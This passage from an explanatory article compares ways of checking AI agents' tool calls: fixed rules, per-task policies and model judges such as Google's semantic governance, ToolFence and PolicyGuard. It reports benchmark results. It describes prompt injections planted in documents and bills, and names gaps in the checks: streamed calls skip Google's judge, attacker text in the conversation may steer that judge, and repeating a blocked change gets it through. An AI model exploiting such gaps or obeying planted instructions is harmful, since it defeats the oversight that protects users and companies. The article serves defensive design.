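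Wu and colleagues designed this test around the weakness that Caper fixes. The gap was smaller on SABER, a benchmark with a wider range of harms. With no check, 19.7% of tasks there ended in harm, compared with 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. Auto mode also ran with an OpenAI model as its judge, so these figures don't measure the product as Anthropic ships it. Neither benchmark tested for a tool that behaves well during the trial and causes harm later, which an attacker could write.

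Caper's method would suit the shop's log commands but not refunds, because a trial run that reached the payment provider would already have moved the money.

### Google's judge and company rules

Google is previewing semantic governance policies, a judge for companies' own agents. According to Google Cloud, the judge receives the user's request, the conversation so far, a list of the available tools, the proposed call and the company's rules, which stay in plain language and are not translated into a policy language. The call must match the user's request and comply with every applicable rule, though a company can turn off the first check.

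Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, describes Google's example of a finance agent. The company has one rule, which is that unreleased results may go only to company addresses. The judge permits an email to the controller and refuses one to an outside investor. When a document contains hidden instructions for the agent to delete some drafts, the judge refuses the deletion too, because the user never asked for it.

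After a refusal, Google's system replaces the tool call in the model's response with a message giving the reason, so the agent can explain the problem to the user. The reasons also go into a log. Unlike Anthropic's judge, Google's uses the earlier conversation. This should help it work out which job or file the user meant, but if the conversation includes text from emails or documents, an attacker may be able to use that text to give the judge instructions too.

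Sehrawat, an engineer at Google, warns that the judge's verdicts may vary and recommends a trial period in which it only records what it would have blocked. Pogorelec also reports that the judge doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece as the model writes them. A company that relies on this check therefore has to prevent its agents from streaming, or their calls will skip it. Neither Google Cloud's documentation nor Pogorelec's report gives an error rate.

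One of Google Cloud's sample plain-language rules allows refunds only up to $80. A line of Cedar enforces that limit more reliably and costs almost nothing to run. Plain-language rules make more sense when an action's parameters don't show whether it breaks the rule, as with a rule against sharing confidential plans.

### A judge only for missing permissions

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, combine a policy for each task with a judge. A model that receives only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions writes the permissions. Each one specifies a tool, an effect, the source of each sensitive value, the stage of the task and a budget. A fixed monitor then checks every call, with three possible results:

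- If a permission covers the call, it runs.
- If the call violates a permission's conditions, the monitor refuses it and records the refusal.
- If the task has no permission of that kind, a separate judge considers whether the request requires one.

The monitor is a kind of Petri net, a model in which a step can happen only when the right tokens are present. Only an authorized source can create a permission token, and text from a tool never can. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. That payment uses up the token, so a second payment to the same recipient fails. A planted instruction to pay someone else also fails, because that recipient came from the wrong source.

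If the judge grants a missing permission, the call goes back to the monitor, which still checks the call's values. The agent can reuse the permission during the task, so the judge doesn't have to consider every similar call. For the shop's agent, a judge might permit `zcat` on files in the log folder, and the monitor would then handle the call for the next compressed log without consulting the judge.

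With Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, attack success fell from 21.2% to 0%, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by 2 percentage points. In the runs that Li and colleagues timed, the agent took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL, the strict data-flow defence mentioned earlier. The weak point is the judge, because the monitor will enforce any permission the judge grants, even one the user wouldn't want.

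### Fixed rules or a model judge?

The approaches fail in different ways:

| | Rules written by people | Policy written for each task | Judge for each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the same call get the same answer? | Yes, in the same state | Yes under one policy, but the model may write a different policy next time | Not always |
| What happens to an action nobody foresaw? | Refused, unless a general rule covers it | Permitted if the model thinks the task needs it | Judged when it comes up |
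| What does each check cost? | Milliseconds | Milliseconds, plus model calls to write and update the policy | A model call, often a few seconds |
| What is the typical mistake? | A rule that is missing or too broad | A permission that the task doesn't need | Misreading what the user agreed to |

Wu and colleagues' test gives a rough idea of the delay and cost a judge adds. Caper's judge took a median of 3.3 seconds without the report of effects and 3.2 seconds with it, and preparing the isolated copy added about half a second. A task cost about two cents. The delay and cost are minor for one refund but add up for an agent that runs hundreds of commands in an afternoon, which is why auto mode skips the judge for most actions.

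False alarms are harder to compare, because each test counts them on different material. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, offer a rare direct comparison between fixed code and a model judge under the same policy. They used 50 airline customer-service tasks with GPT-5.4 as the agent. In 24, it had to avoid a forbidden change, and in the other 26 it had to make a permitted one:

| Check | Forbidden-change tasks handled correctly | Permitted changes completed |
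|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| ToolGuard, fixed code for each tool | 96.9% | 21.2% |
| PolicyGuard, a model judge for each change | 100% | 44.2% |

The fixed code prevented more violations than no check but halved the number of permitted changes completed. The judge did better on both counts. With only 26 tasks, these results aren't conclusive. If a task counts only when all four attempts succeed, all three versions completed 19.2% of the permitted changes.

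Checking actions one at a time, whether by code or by a judge, helps little when a task depends on following a whole procedure. In the telecom tasks, an agent has to diagnose a fault, guide the customer through a fix and confirm that it worked, often without changing anything itself. PolicyGuard raised the share of these tasks completed in all four attempts from 19.3% to just 20.2%. Kang and colleagues' own system, which tracks the whole procedure and notifies the agent of the next missing step, reached 61.4%. Its feedback is mostly advisory, however, and an agent can get a blocked change through by ignoring the advice and immediately repeating the change.

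Products therefore combine several kinds of check. Claude Code uses the user's own rules and the judge, and brings in a person after repeated refusals. Google Cloud adds its judge to existing access rights and rate limits, so an agent needs both permission to use a tool and the judge's approval of the call.

The order matters because it determines what a judge's mistake can let through. When Google's judge wrongly approves a call that the access rules already permit, the company is no worse off than it would be without a judge. But when ToolFence's judge wrongly grants a missing permission, it lets through an action that default deny would have stopped. A company should be much more careful about letting a judge grant missing permissions, and it should never let a judge override a prohibition.

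The shop can keep its refund limits in fixed rules, because a judge could add little there and might make mistakes. It could let a judge approve unfamiliar commands for reading logs, as long as the agent works in an isolated environment without the payment key. It should keep refusing unfamiliar actions that spend money or delete something by default, and alert a developer whenever it refuses one.
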